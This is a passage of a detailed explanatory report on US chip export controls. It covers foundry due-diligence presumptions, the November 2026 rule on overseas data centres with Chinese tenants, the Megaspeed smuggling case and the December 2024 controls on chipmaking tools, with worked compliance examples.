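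The dies in the 910C measure about 665 square millimeters each, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Under the limits in force since November 2023, a data-center die of that size falls outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below 2,128. TSMC could measure the area, but it depended on the customer for the TPP. A customer could understate the TPP or claim that the chip was not meant for data centers, which would raise the limit to 4,800.

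To help foundries, BIS introduced a red flag in 2023. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry was to assume that it probably needed a license, whatever the customer said. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. The Huawei die may well be an example. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a process of the same generation, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. At that density, the 665-square-millimeter Huawei die would have about 44 billion, which is below the red flag's threshold.

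### The January 2025 presumption

BIS based its rules on facts that foundries and packaging companies can check themselves. Since January 31, 2025, these companies have had to presume that any advanced-node logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is intended for data centers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that the presumption of data-center use matters because it rules out the higher limit for chips not intended for data centers.

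The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies. BIS also imposed a worldwide license requirement for chips in 3A090.a, so a foundry needed a license for a presumed AI chip whatever its destination, unless it could overcome the presumption or use a license exception. A customer's assurance alone is not enough to overcome the presumption. The rule provides three ways to do so.

If a chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized", the foundry can rely on a datasheet that gives the chip's TPP and performance density. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Other companies can apply unless their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Applicants must describe their ownership and the advanced chips they expect to design, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

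Authorized status is temporary and doesn't require BIS to vet the designer first. It covers designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 and A:5, which consist mainly of US allies and partners. They must also have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and must agree to supply the foundry with information for BIS.

**Packaging by the foundry.** If the foundry packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text published in January 2025 has no separate figure for 2028.)

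**Packaging by an approved company.** Any of the 24 approved packaging companies can make the same attestation. The list includes ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and Samsung. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there is no corresponding list of approved foundries.

The count covers all the advanced logic dies in the package, so a designer can't get under the limit by splitting a large die into smaller ones and having them packaged together. The simplest way to estimate the count is to multiply the area of each die by the highest number of transistors per square millimeter that the process can produce. This usually overestimates the count. If the result is over the limit, the company can use design-checking software to estimate the real number from the layout file.

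The foundry also has to send BIS a quarterly report on authorized designers, with each designer's contact details, the products and the quantities sold. It attaches a form with 21 questions about the customer, such as whether the company lacks a website, has a phone number with another country's code, shares senior managers with a restricted company, or is paying more than the market price. The foundry has to investigate any "yes" it can't explain before it goes ahead.

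These checks would probably have stopped Sophgo's order even without the Entity List. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer, and a die with 44 billion transistors would have exceeded the transistor limit.

### An order for a camera chip

Suppose that in February 2025 a startup in Penang, Malaysia, orders a chip for security cameras from TSMC. The die measures 200 square millimeters, and TSMC will make it on a process that fits up to 100 million transistors into each square millimeter.

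1. The process is more advanced than 16/14 nanometers, so TSMC has to presume that the camera chip is an AI chip for data centers.
2. The startup is not on the approved list. Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so the startup isn't authorized either, and TSMC can't rely on its datasheet.
3. TSMC multiplies 200 by 100 million and gets 20 billion transistors. If TSMC or an approved company such as ASE packages the chip in Taiwan and attests to the count, TSMC doesn't need a license.
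4. The startup then asks for a version with two dies in one package. The simple method gives 40 billion, which is over the limit. TSMC runs its software on the layout and finds 13 billion transistors per die, or 26 billion in all, so this version also passes.
5. To save money, the startup asks TSMC to send bare dies to a small packaging company that is not on BIS's list. Nobody whose count BIS accepts will see the finished product, so the presumption stands and TSMC needs a license.

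### The changes of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, as part of its rule on data centers abroad, BIS stopped accepting transistor counts for many designers. The Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the change in most detail. Foundries and approved packaging companies can no longer use a count to overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5. These groups include China, Russia and much of Central Asia and the Middle East. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries for which the rule added license requirements.

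| Designer | Accepted evidence under the January 2025 rule | Accepted evidence since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (approved) | Datasheet or transistor count | Datasheet or transistor count |
| A German startup (authorized) | Datasheet or transistor count | Datasheet while its status lasts, or transistor count |
| A Philippine startup | Transistor count | Transistor count |
| A Malaysian startup | Transistor count | None, unless BIS approves it as a designer |
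| A Chinese company | Transistor count | None |

Either the Penang startup now has to get onto the approved list, or TSMC has to get a license for the startup's camera chip. A Chinese designer can't apply for the list under the 2025 criteria, so its foundry needs a license for every advanced logic chip, however small. This affects chips for ordinary consumer products, such as Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometer process. By Xiaomi's figures, the processor has 19 billion transistors, so it would have passed the count before November.

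The Bureau of Industry and Security said the change gives the government critical oversight of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced chip factories elsewhere. It considers the risk of diversion in the five added countries higher than normal. According to 이, the government wants to prevent Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit.

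That fear is reasonable, because 30 billion transistors are enough for a controlled chip, although BIS wrote in 2025 that a product below that limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. If performance fell in proportion to transistor count, a smaller version with 29 billion would have a TPP of about 5,700, well above the main TPP limit of 4,800. A buyer would need to connect nearly three of these to match each H100, which would be inconvenient but not prohibitive.

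### Complaints about enforcement and cost

In his letter, Moolenaar warned that BIS had left it unclear whether the foundry rule was still in force. The rule relied on a worldwide license requirement introduced in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. A foundry could therefore argue that it was free to send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reflected the confusion, reporting that the administration had said it would not enforce the foundry rule itself. Moolenaar added that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

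He proposed that BIS either publish guidance confirming that the license requirement still applied to foundries, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies. In November BIS rescinded the rule, including its worldwide license requirement, and kept the presumption. In its summary of the new rule, BIS described license requirements for particular countries and for companies based in China and other D:5 countries, but no separate worldwide requirement for foundries. If there is none, the weakness in the old system remains, because a foundry that receives an order from a front company in, say, the Philippines has to discover the Chinese owner through its own research.

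The complaints about cost come mainly from the other side. 이 reports that small designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor count, and that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies may suffer from its loss. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean. The timing is also awkward for Southeast Asian designers. *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* (Tan, 2026) reported in October that Malaysian companies and Singapore's Quest Global had joined an alliance around Rapidus's 2-nanometer process, far below the 16/14-nanometer threshold. Morrison Foerster advises designers, foundries and packaging companies to review their contracts and compliance procedures, and to consider raising their concerns with BIS.

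BIS argued in 2025 that the burden would be minimal because only a few foundries can make such chips, and they are best placed to collect the information. It also said that most of their revenue came from designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries, who could go ahead without a license. A company that BIS rejects for the approved list can apply again, and foundries can seek licenses for its chips.

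BIS has also given more time to authorized designers, who were originally going to lose that status after April 13, 2026 unless they had applied for approval. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. After that date, an applicant remains authorized for only 180 days from the day it applied. A company that applies on December 31 can therefore keep the status until late June 2027, while one that applied in June 2026 and is still waiting for an answer loses it when the deadline passes.

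BIS estimated that the extension would add 75 requests and 38 hours of work, or about half an hour per request. That seems far too low for an application that covers a company's ownership, its links to governments and armed forces, and the technical details of every advanced chip it expects to design.

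## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers and five more countries

Besides changing the checks on foundries, the November 2026 rule covers finished AI chips outside China. Before the rule, a Chinese company could rent controlled chips in a foreign data center without anyone needing a US license. Smugglers could also order chips for Singapore or Malaysia, since exports there usually needed no license, and send them on to China. Sending them on was illegal, but BIS had little chance of catching it in advance. The rule adds a license requirement to address each gap.

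### Renting instead of buying

BIS's old view was that remote use of a computer is not an export. Someone who logs in to a distant server gets results from it, but no hardware and usually no controlled software. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014.

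After BIS began to restrict AI chips, Nvidia needed a license to send a single H100 to Shanghai, but the old opinions still let a Shanghai company rent thousands of them in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The company could train a model there and take it home. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits each it takes up about 671 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. Training data can also be carried on drives, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports of people taking suitcases full of them to rented servers abroad.

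### The Megaspeed case

The license requirements of October 2023 did not cover Singapore and several of its neighbors. A seller could ship AI chips to a Singaporean company without a BIS license, provided the company had no parent in China or another restricted country.

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors, according to a 2025 New York Times report described in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The company allegedly made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties. Renting out the chips was legal, but sending them to China without a license was not.

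The Department of Justice (2026) gave a chronology of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

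On December 8, 2026, prosecutors linked Megaspeed to a smuggling case they had brought in March. They added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager there. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao coordinated shipments to China and used his companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military.

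The indictment values the servers in the whole scheme at more than $2.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). If a server with eight Nvidia chips cost $300,000, that would be about 67,000 chips. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the schemers allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left for China.

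No court has yet tested these claims. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. A former Super Micro contractor charged in March pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed said in November that its business was lawful and that it had procedures for complying with US export controls. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it has refused to deal with Megaspeed since February 2025.

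*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement either. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. He also said that Nvidia could hardly control diversion by its "customer's customer's customer". At about the same time, Nvidia delayed its quarterly report while it examined possible export control violations.

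Members of Congress have also questioned the Commerce Department's role in this. House Democrats asked in a letter of November 19 how Nvidia had influenced the investigation, if at all, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The Republican chairman of another House committee asked both Nvidia and Commerce for briefings.

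If the prosecutors are right, the shipments were already illegal under the old rules, so the problem was detecting them. A license requirement for Singapore would have let BIS review each order before the servers left. But the application would have named one of the alleged front companies, and BIS would still have had to find out who was behind it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried to deal with diversion by requiring a license for AI chips almost everywhere. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost freely. The existing restrictions stayed in place for Macau and the D:5 countries.

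Every other country was in the middle tier, which included India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and all five countries in the November 2026 rule. Each had a general allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A small buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) outside that allowance. A large American cloud company could apply for a status that let it build data centers abroad without a license for each shipment, but it could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule that set these tiers also created a code, 4E091, for the unpublished parameters of the most advanced AI models.

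Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Industry had protested, as had governments that objected to second-tier status. The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the rule stayed in the regulations, and companies had to work out which parts of the regulations still applied.

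### The headquarters guidance of May 2026

On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to settle one of these questions. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license for AI chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies wherever the company itself is located, so a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent is covered. BIS said the requirement had been in effect since November 17, 2023.

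The doubt arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved the older license requirement from one section of the regulations to another, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Once BIS promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters began to ask whether the promise also covered the requirement it had moved. Two days before the guidance, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that no restrictions were left on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips.

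A BIS spokesperson said the requirements had been in place since 2023, Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that BIS had needed to issue the statement because it had opened a gap by not enforcing the requirements. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump administration officials argued among themselves about the same thing that week.

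BIS has the stronger legal argument. A promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal an older requirement, and in January 2026 BIS had published a licensing policy that treated sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad as needing a license. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* also describes the requirement as fully in force throughout. But BIS had let the uncertainty last for more than a year, and, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it allows data centers that may have received chips without a required license to keep using them until it says otherwise.

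It isn't clear how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in that period. Tom's Hardware reports a claim of hundreds of thousands and suggests that the gap could help explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But American cloud companies were also building data centers there, so the rise alone is weak evidence of Chinese purchases.

### What counts as significant computing

The guidance covered chips that a Chinese company bought, wherever it put them, but not chips that it rented. The November rule deals mainly with chips that Chinese companies rent.

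BIS attached the license requirement to the chips rather than declaring cloud computing to be an export. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that AI chips are for a data center anywhere abroad that will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. A company is again considered to be from a place if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips the tenants can access.

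| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100, H800 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

These are small numbers for a modern data center. A group of 757 H200s draws about half a megawatt. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of 32 million, and used about 2.8 million chip-hours. On 757 chips the same work would take five months instead of two. A tenant willing to wait could still train a model of V3's size without triggering the requirement, but not a model that needs tens of thousands of chips.

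Splitting the work between sites does not necessarily avoid the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Despite the de minimis rule, a controlled US chip still counts after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

The requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a data center has no Chinese tenants when it opens and takes on a large one two years later, its owner or operator then needs a license, even if it bought the chips secondhand. Data centers that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews all these applications case by case.

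BIS expects exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or the D:5 countries. These checks are wider than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer is headquartered. A Singaporean startup with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder does not need a license on that ground alone, but its host has to find out about the shareholder and consider whether the startup is really Singaporean. A founder who moves both the head office and the top holding company out of Beijing may escape the license requirement.

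The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a user sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This spares hosts a lot of paperwork, since ranking videos and products takes a great deal of computing. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all run large recommender systems and also develop language models, and the same chips can run both kinds of system.

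According to Wiley, US export controls did not stop data centers from serving Chinese customers remotely before November 2026. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule nevertheless makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. A host that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions now has reason to ask a lawyer whether BIS still stands by them.

The rule also does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. BIS wrote the new requirement for exports to overseas data centers and for transfers within foreign countries, and renting chips in Virginia involves neither.

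### Licenses for the five countries

Under a separate requirement, exporters need a license to send any controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. BIS cites the risk of diversion as its reason. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this license, but the exporter must report the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion resembles the status that the Diffusion Rule offered to large cloud companies, but BIS mentions no 7 percent limit in its summary. The exclusion applies only to the country requirement, so an American company that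 rents 1,000 H200s in Johor to a Chinese developer still needs a license.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also use the Entity List or temporary export bans against the companies and people involved. An import restriction would presumably worry Malaysia or Thailand more than a chip license requirement, since both sell many other things to the United States besides computing power.

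Criminal cases support the choice of countries in Southeast Asia. In Florida, prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake real estate company in Tampa to send Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). They told the court that 400 A100s had reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged executives in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips that allegedly went through Japan and Indonesia, according to an automated summary in the OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026).

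The Taiwanese case also shows the weakness of any list, because Japan is not on this one, and neither is the Philippines. Smugglers can change routes faster than BIS can change a regulation, although the Secretary's power to add countries should help. The argument for including Brazil is harder to judge, because Brazil is thousands of miles from the alleged smuggling routes in these cases and BIS's summary gives the same general reason for all five countries.

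### A Chinese tenant in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H200s for a data center in Johor in 2025. One of its tenants is registered in Singapore, but its parent is an online retailer in Hangzhou, so the computing power the tenant rents counts as supplied to a Chinese company. The Malaysian company has no other Chinese tenants.

| What the tenant rents | TPP | Does the host need a license? |
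|---|---|---|
| 700 H200s to train a language model | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H200s to train a language model | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 800 H200s to recommend products in the parent's shop | 12.7 million | No |
| 400 in Johor and 400 at the host's Indonesian site, run as one system | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 in Johor and 400 from an unrelated company in Thailand | 6.3 million at each | No, unless the two sites are linked |

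If the tenant started with 700 chips and wants 100 more, the host needs a license before giving the tenant access to them, even though the chips have been in the same building since 2025 and are not being shipped. If the tenant already had 800 chips before the rule came out, the host can keep providing access until February 17 while it applies for a license. It could also take back 43 chips, leaving the tenant with 757.

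BIS describes the limit in terms of computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it for "companies", so a cautious host with more than one Chinese tenant would add together the computing power it provides to them. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

If the host wants to buy another 1,000 H200s for a Malaysian bank, the exporter needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, whether or not the host has ever had a Chinese tenant. If an American company owned the data center, the exporter could ship the chips and report the sale, but the rows in the table would stay the same.

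### What a host can find out

The retailer's subsidiary is an easy case, because a company registry would probably show its parent. A tenant that wants to hide its identity can rent through a reseller, or through a company whose registered owner holds the shares for someone else. BIS covers "direct or indirect" access, so the host is supposed to look past the reseller. That may be difficult, because tenants often encrypt their data and a contract may forbid the host to inspect what they run.

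The high threshold makes this more manageable. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H200s cost about $13 million a year. A host can reasonably ask a customer of that size for accounts, ownership records and references, and it doesn't have to investigate everyone who rents one chip for an afternoon. The EAR's broad definition of knowledge covers a host that avoids asking questions, but a host deceived by good forgeries has a defense. The weak point is that a tenant can use different names to rent from several unrelated hosts, staying below the limit at each.

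The recommender exemption is probably harder to police, since a host has to know what the tenant is doing as well as who it is. Power use and network traffic may give some indication, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the load from a shopping site rises and falls with its customers. But a tenant could mix the two. The location checks that some members of Congress want built into chips would not settle this, because they would show only that a chip was in Johor, not what it was running.

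BIS will depend heavily on what hosts tell it, because it is a small agency that now has to judge applications for five more countries and for data centers around the world. It also did not write the rules it has to administer. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement could be slow, since about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the first charges that mention the company. The alleged replica servers in that case suggest that even a visit by inspectors may not be enough.

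The government points to its prosecutions. In November, the Justice Department counted 17 defendants charged by the Trump administration in six investigations into the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The new licenses could make such cases easier to bring, because a false statement on an application is itself an offense and leaves a written record. John Moolenaar, whose committee had pressed BIS over the foundry rule, welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

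### Lost sales and the H200 licenses

American chipmakers may lose business if hosts turn Chinese tenants away and buy fewer chips, or if buyers in the five countries choose a supplier whose products need no US license. Chinese companies that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad also have more reason to use Huawei's at home, as their government wants. But as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that doesn't go to a host with Chinese tenants will go to another buyer.

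The objection about consistency is harder to answer. If the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for ByteDance were all H200s, their combined TPP would be about 1.2 billion, 99 times the amount that triggers a license for a data center abroad. Those chips were for use in China, where US inspectors have little access, whereas a host in Malaysia can at least cut off a tenant that breaks the rules. BIS can reply that it reviews both kinds of application case by case, so it could allow the rental too. But if it refuses a license for 800 of these chips in Johor, it will have to explain why ByteDance may own 75,000 of them in China.

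The Malaysian host's own complaint is that to expand, it needs a supplier willing to apply for a license and wait for BIS, while a nearby American competitor can order the same chips without a license.

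## The December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of both advanced chips and the machines that make them. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of these machines, but ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with the Americans in etching and deposition. In December 2024 BIS claimed jurisdiction over almost any advanced tool in the world that contains a chip, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries.

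### The controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS created a new code, 3B090, for tools it considered essential for making advanced-node chips. A year later it added more tools and moved them all into two existing codes, 3B001 for manufacturing equipment and 3B002 for test equipment. BIS reasoned that using existing codes would make compliance and enforcement easier worldwide (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

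The entries describe what a machine can do and don't name models. For example, an etching machine falls under 3B001 if it uses pulsed radio-frequency power, its gas valves switch in less than 300 milliseconds, and the plate that holds the wafer has at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. An exporter needs a license to send that machine to any customer in Macau or a D:5 country, including a factory that makes only older chips.

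Such descriptions are easy to get wrong. One commenter told BIS that its 2022 text covered a type of tungsten deposition machine that factories had used for more than two decades. Another pointed out that the entry on cobalt plating covered only electroplating, although factories could also plate cobalt chemically. BIS changed both entries in 2023.

The end-use control depends on the factory instead of the tool. If exporters know that a factory in Macau or a D:5 country makes advanced-node chips, they need a license for anything subject to the EAR that will help make chips there, even EAR99 goods. If they don't know how advanced the factory is, they still need a license for the tools, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the Commerce Control List.

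In December 2024, BIS changed its definition of advanced DRAM, and therefore which memory factories the controls cover. It had counted DRAM as advanced if its half-pitch, a measure of how closely the lines on a chip are spaced, was 18 nanometers or less. But manufacturers could pack in more memory without shrinking the half-pitch that far, by redesigning the memory cell or stacking dies. BIS replaced the half-pitch test with limits on cell area and density, and tightened those limits in January 2025.

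US citizens, residents and companies also need a license to ship or service foreign tools for advanced-node factories in Macau and the D:5 countries. For the most advanced tools, they need one regardless of what the factory makes. In October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A year later, BIS relaxed the restriction for employees of companies from the United States and close allies, so an American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker can now repair a machine in China without a personal US license.

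### New tools and a looser category

The December 2024 rule added controls on 24 types of tools and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security divided the tools by how closely it associated them with advanced-node chips:

| Code | BIS's view of the tools | Examples | When a US exporter needs a license for China |
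|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001 (advanced entries) | Specific to advanced-node chips | Machines that etch the deep holes for high-bandwidth memory, the most precise nanoimprint lithography | Always |
| 3B993 | Enable advanced-node chips but also have ordinary uses | Less advanced immersion lithography, inspection tools that find defects of 21 nanometers or smaller | If the buyer is on the Entity List, or the factory makes or may make advanced-node chips |
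| 3B994 | Support advanced-node chips but also have ordinary uses | Certain ion implanters, some optical measuring tools | Same as 3B993 |

BIS aimed several of the new entries at memory production. To make the vertical wires in a stack of high-bandwidth memory, a factory first etches narrow holes through the silicon. One entry covers machines that etch faster than 7 microns per minute and make holes that are at least ten times as deep as they are wide and vary in depth by no more than 2 percent across the wafer. BIS believes that older processes don't need holes of this shape, and that mass production requires this speed and uniformity.

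The rule also loosened some controls. BIS moved seven kinds of tools, including some etching, annealing and cleaning machines, from 3B001 to 3B993 because factories also use them to make older chips. American companies previously needed a license to sell these tools to any factory in China. They can now sell them without a license to an unlisted factory if they know it makes only older chips.

### Two direct product rules

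BIS introduced two foreign direct product rules because it had found that Chinese companies kept buying tools made outside the United States, including tools that relied on US technology or on chips made with that technology.

The tool rule covers the advanced entries of 3B001 and a related entry in 3B002 when the seller knows that a machine is going to Macau or a D:5 country, whether or not the buyer is on any list.

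The Footnote 5 rule covers a much wider range of tools, including 3B993, 3B994 and some ordinary equipment, but it applies only if a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is a party to the sale in any role, or if the tool will go into equipment that such a company makes or orders. BIS left the advanced tools out because the tool rule already covers them.

Like the older direct product rules, both apply to a machine made with certain US technology or in a plant that depends on it. They also apply if the machine contains a part from such a plant, and that part can be a chip. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that a seller should presume at least one helped make any given chip. A seller can overcome this "red flag" presumption only by showing that no factory used a relevant US tool to make, package or test any chip in the machine.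 ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* calls this the "just one IC" rule, since a single integrated circuit, or chip, can bring a whole machine under the controls.

BIS also set the de minimis threshold at zero for the same tools if they contain a US-origin chip. For example, a $5 million machine containing one $20 American chip would fall under US control, even though the chip accounts for only 0.0004 percent of the machine's value, far below the usual threshold of 25 percent.

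### The 140 additions and the exempt countries

On the same day, BIS added 140 organizations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List, according to its presentation *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024). Many, such as Naura and Piotech, make chipmaking tools, while others run factories or invest in the industry. BIS gave the Footnote 5 mark to only 16 organizations, nine of them new to the list and seven already on it.

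Companies had asked BIS to name the factories they should worry about, and the additions to the Entity List partly met that request. BIS still expects exporters to investigate unlisted customers. Its red flags include a new customer that has the same senior engineers as a listed company, or that asks for a machine the supplier once customized for a listed company.

The 33 exempt countries are mostly in Europe but also include Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not on the list. BIS said that the exempt countries' governments belong to international export control agreements and have the authority to control important tools, but it didn't require them to have used that authority. Other countries can qualify for an exemption from the tool rule only if they control the same tools and apply the same licensing policy as the United States.

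The exemptions can therefore put American companies at a disadvantage. A US company that ships from its own factory in Singapore or Malaysia faces the broad version of the Footnote 5 rule, while a Japanese competitor shipping from Japan faces neither direct product rule. BIS partly allows for this by reviewing Footnote 5 license applications case by case if the buyer could get a foreign machine that does the same job and needs no US license. A company's Entity List entry can set a different policy.

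### An etching machine from Japan or Taiwan

Suppose a Japanese company and a Taiwanese company each make two models of etching machine in their own countries. The advanced model has valves that switch in 200 milliseconds and a plate with 24 temperature elements, so it falls under 3B001. The simpler model has valves that switch in 400 milliseconds and a plate with 12 elements, so it falls under 3B993, where the limits are 500 milliseconds and ten elements. Each machine contains one chip designed in California and made in Taiwan.

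The table shows whether the two direct product rules require a US license for a sale to a factory in China. It assumes that Taiwan has no controls equivalent to US controls.

| Machine | Seller | Footnote 5 factory | Unlisted factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Japanese | No | No |
| Advanced | Taiwanese | Yes | Yes |
| Simpler | Japanese | No | No |
| Simpler | Taiwanese | Yes | No, under the December 2024 text |

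The chip makes all four sales of the advanced machine subject to US law, but the exemption removes the license requirement for the Japanese seller. A chip designed in Osaka would have the same effect as this American-designed one, because BIS presumes that it was also made with a US tool. Both companies still have to check their own governments' rules and the older US controls.

ArentFox Schiff describes a wider Footnote 5 rule that also covers unlisted factories in Macau and the D:5 countries if they make advanced-node logic chips or DRAM. The December 2024 text has no such provision, so BIS seems to have added it later. If so, the last answer in the table becomes "yes" for such a factory.

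The exemption also depends on who is selling and where the machine ships from. If the Japanese company built its machines in Malaysia and shipped them from there, it would need a license in every case where the Taiwanese company does. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan would need a license for the advanced machine, and for the simpler machine if it was going to a Footnote 5 factory. A South Korean company would need a license to sell the simpler machine to the Footnote 5 factory unless South Korea had an equivalent control.

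### The control on high-bandwidth memory

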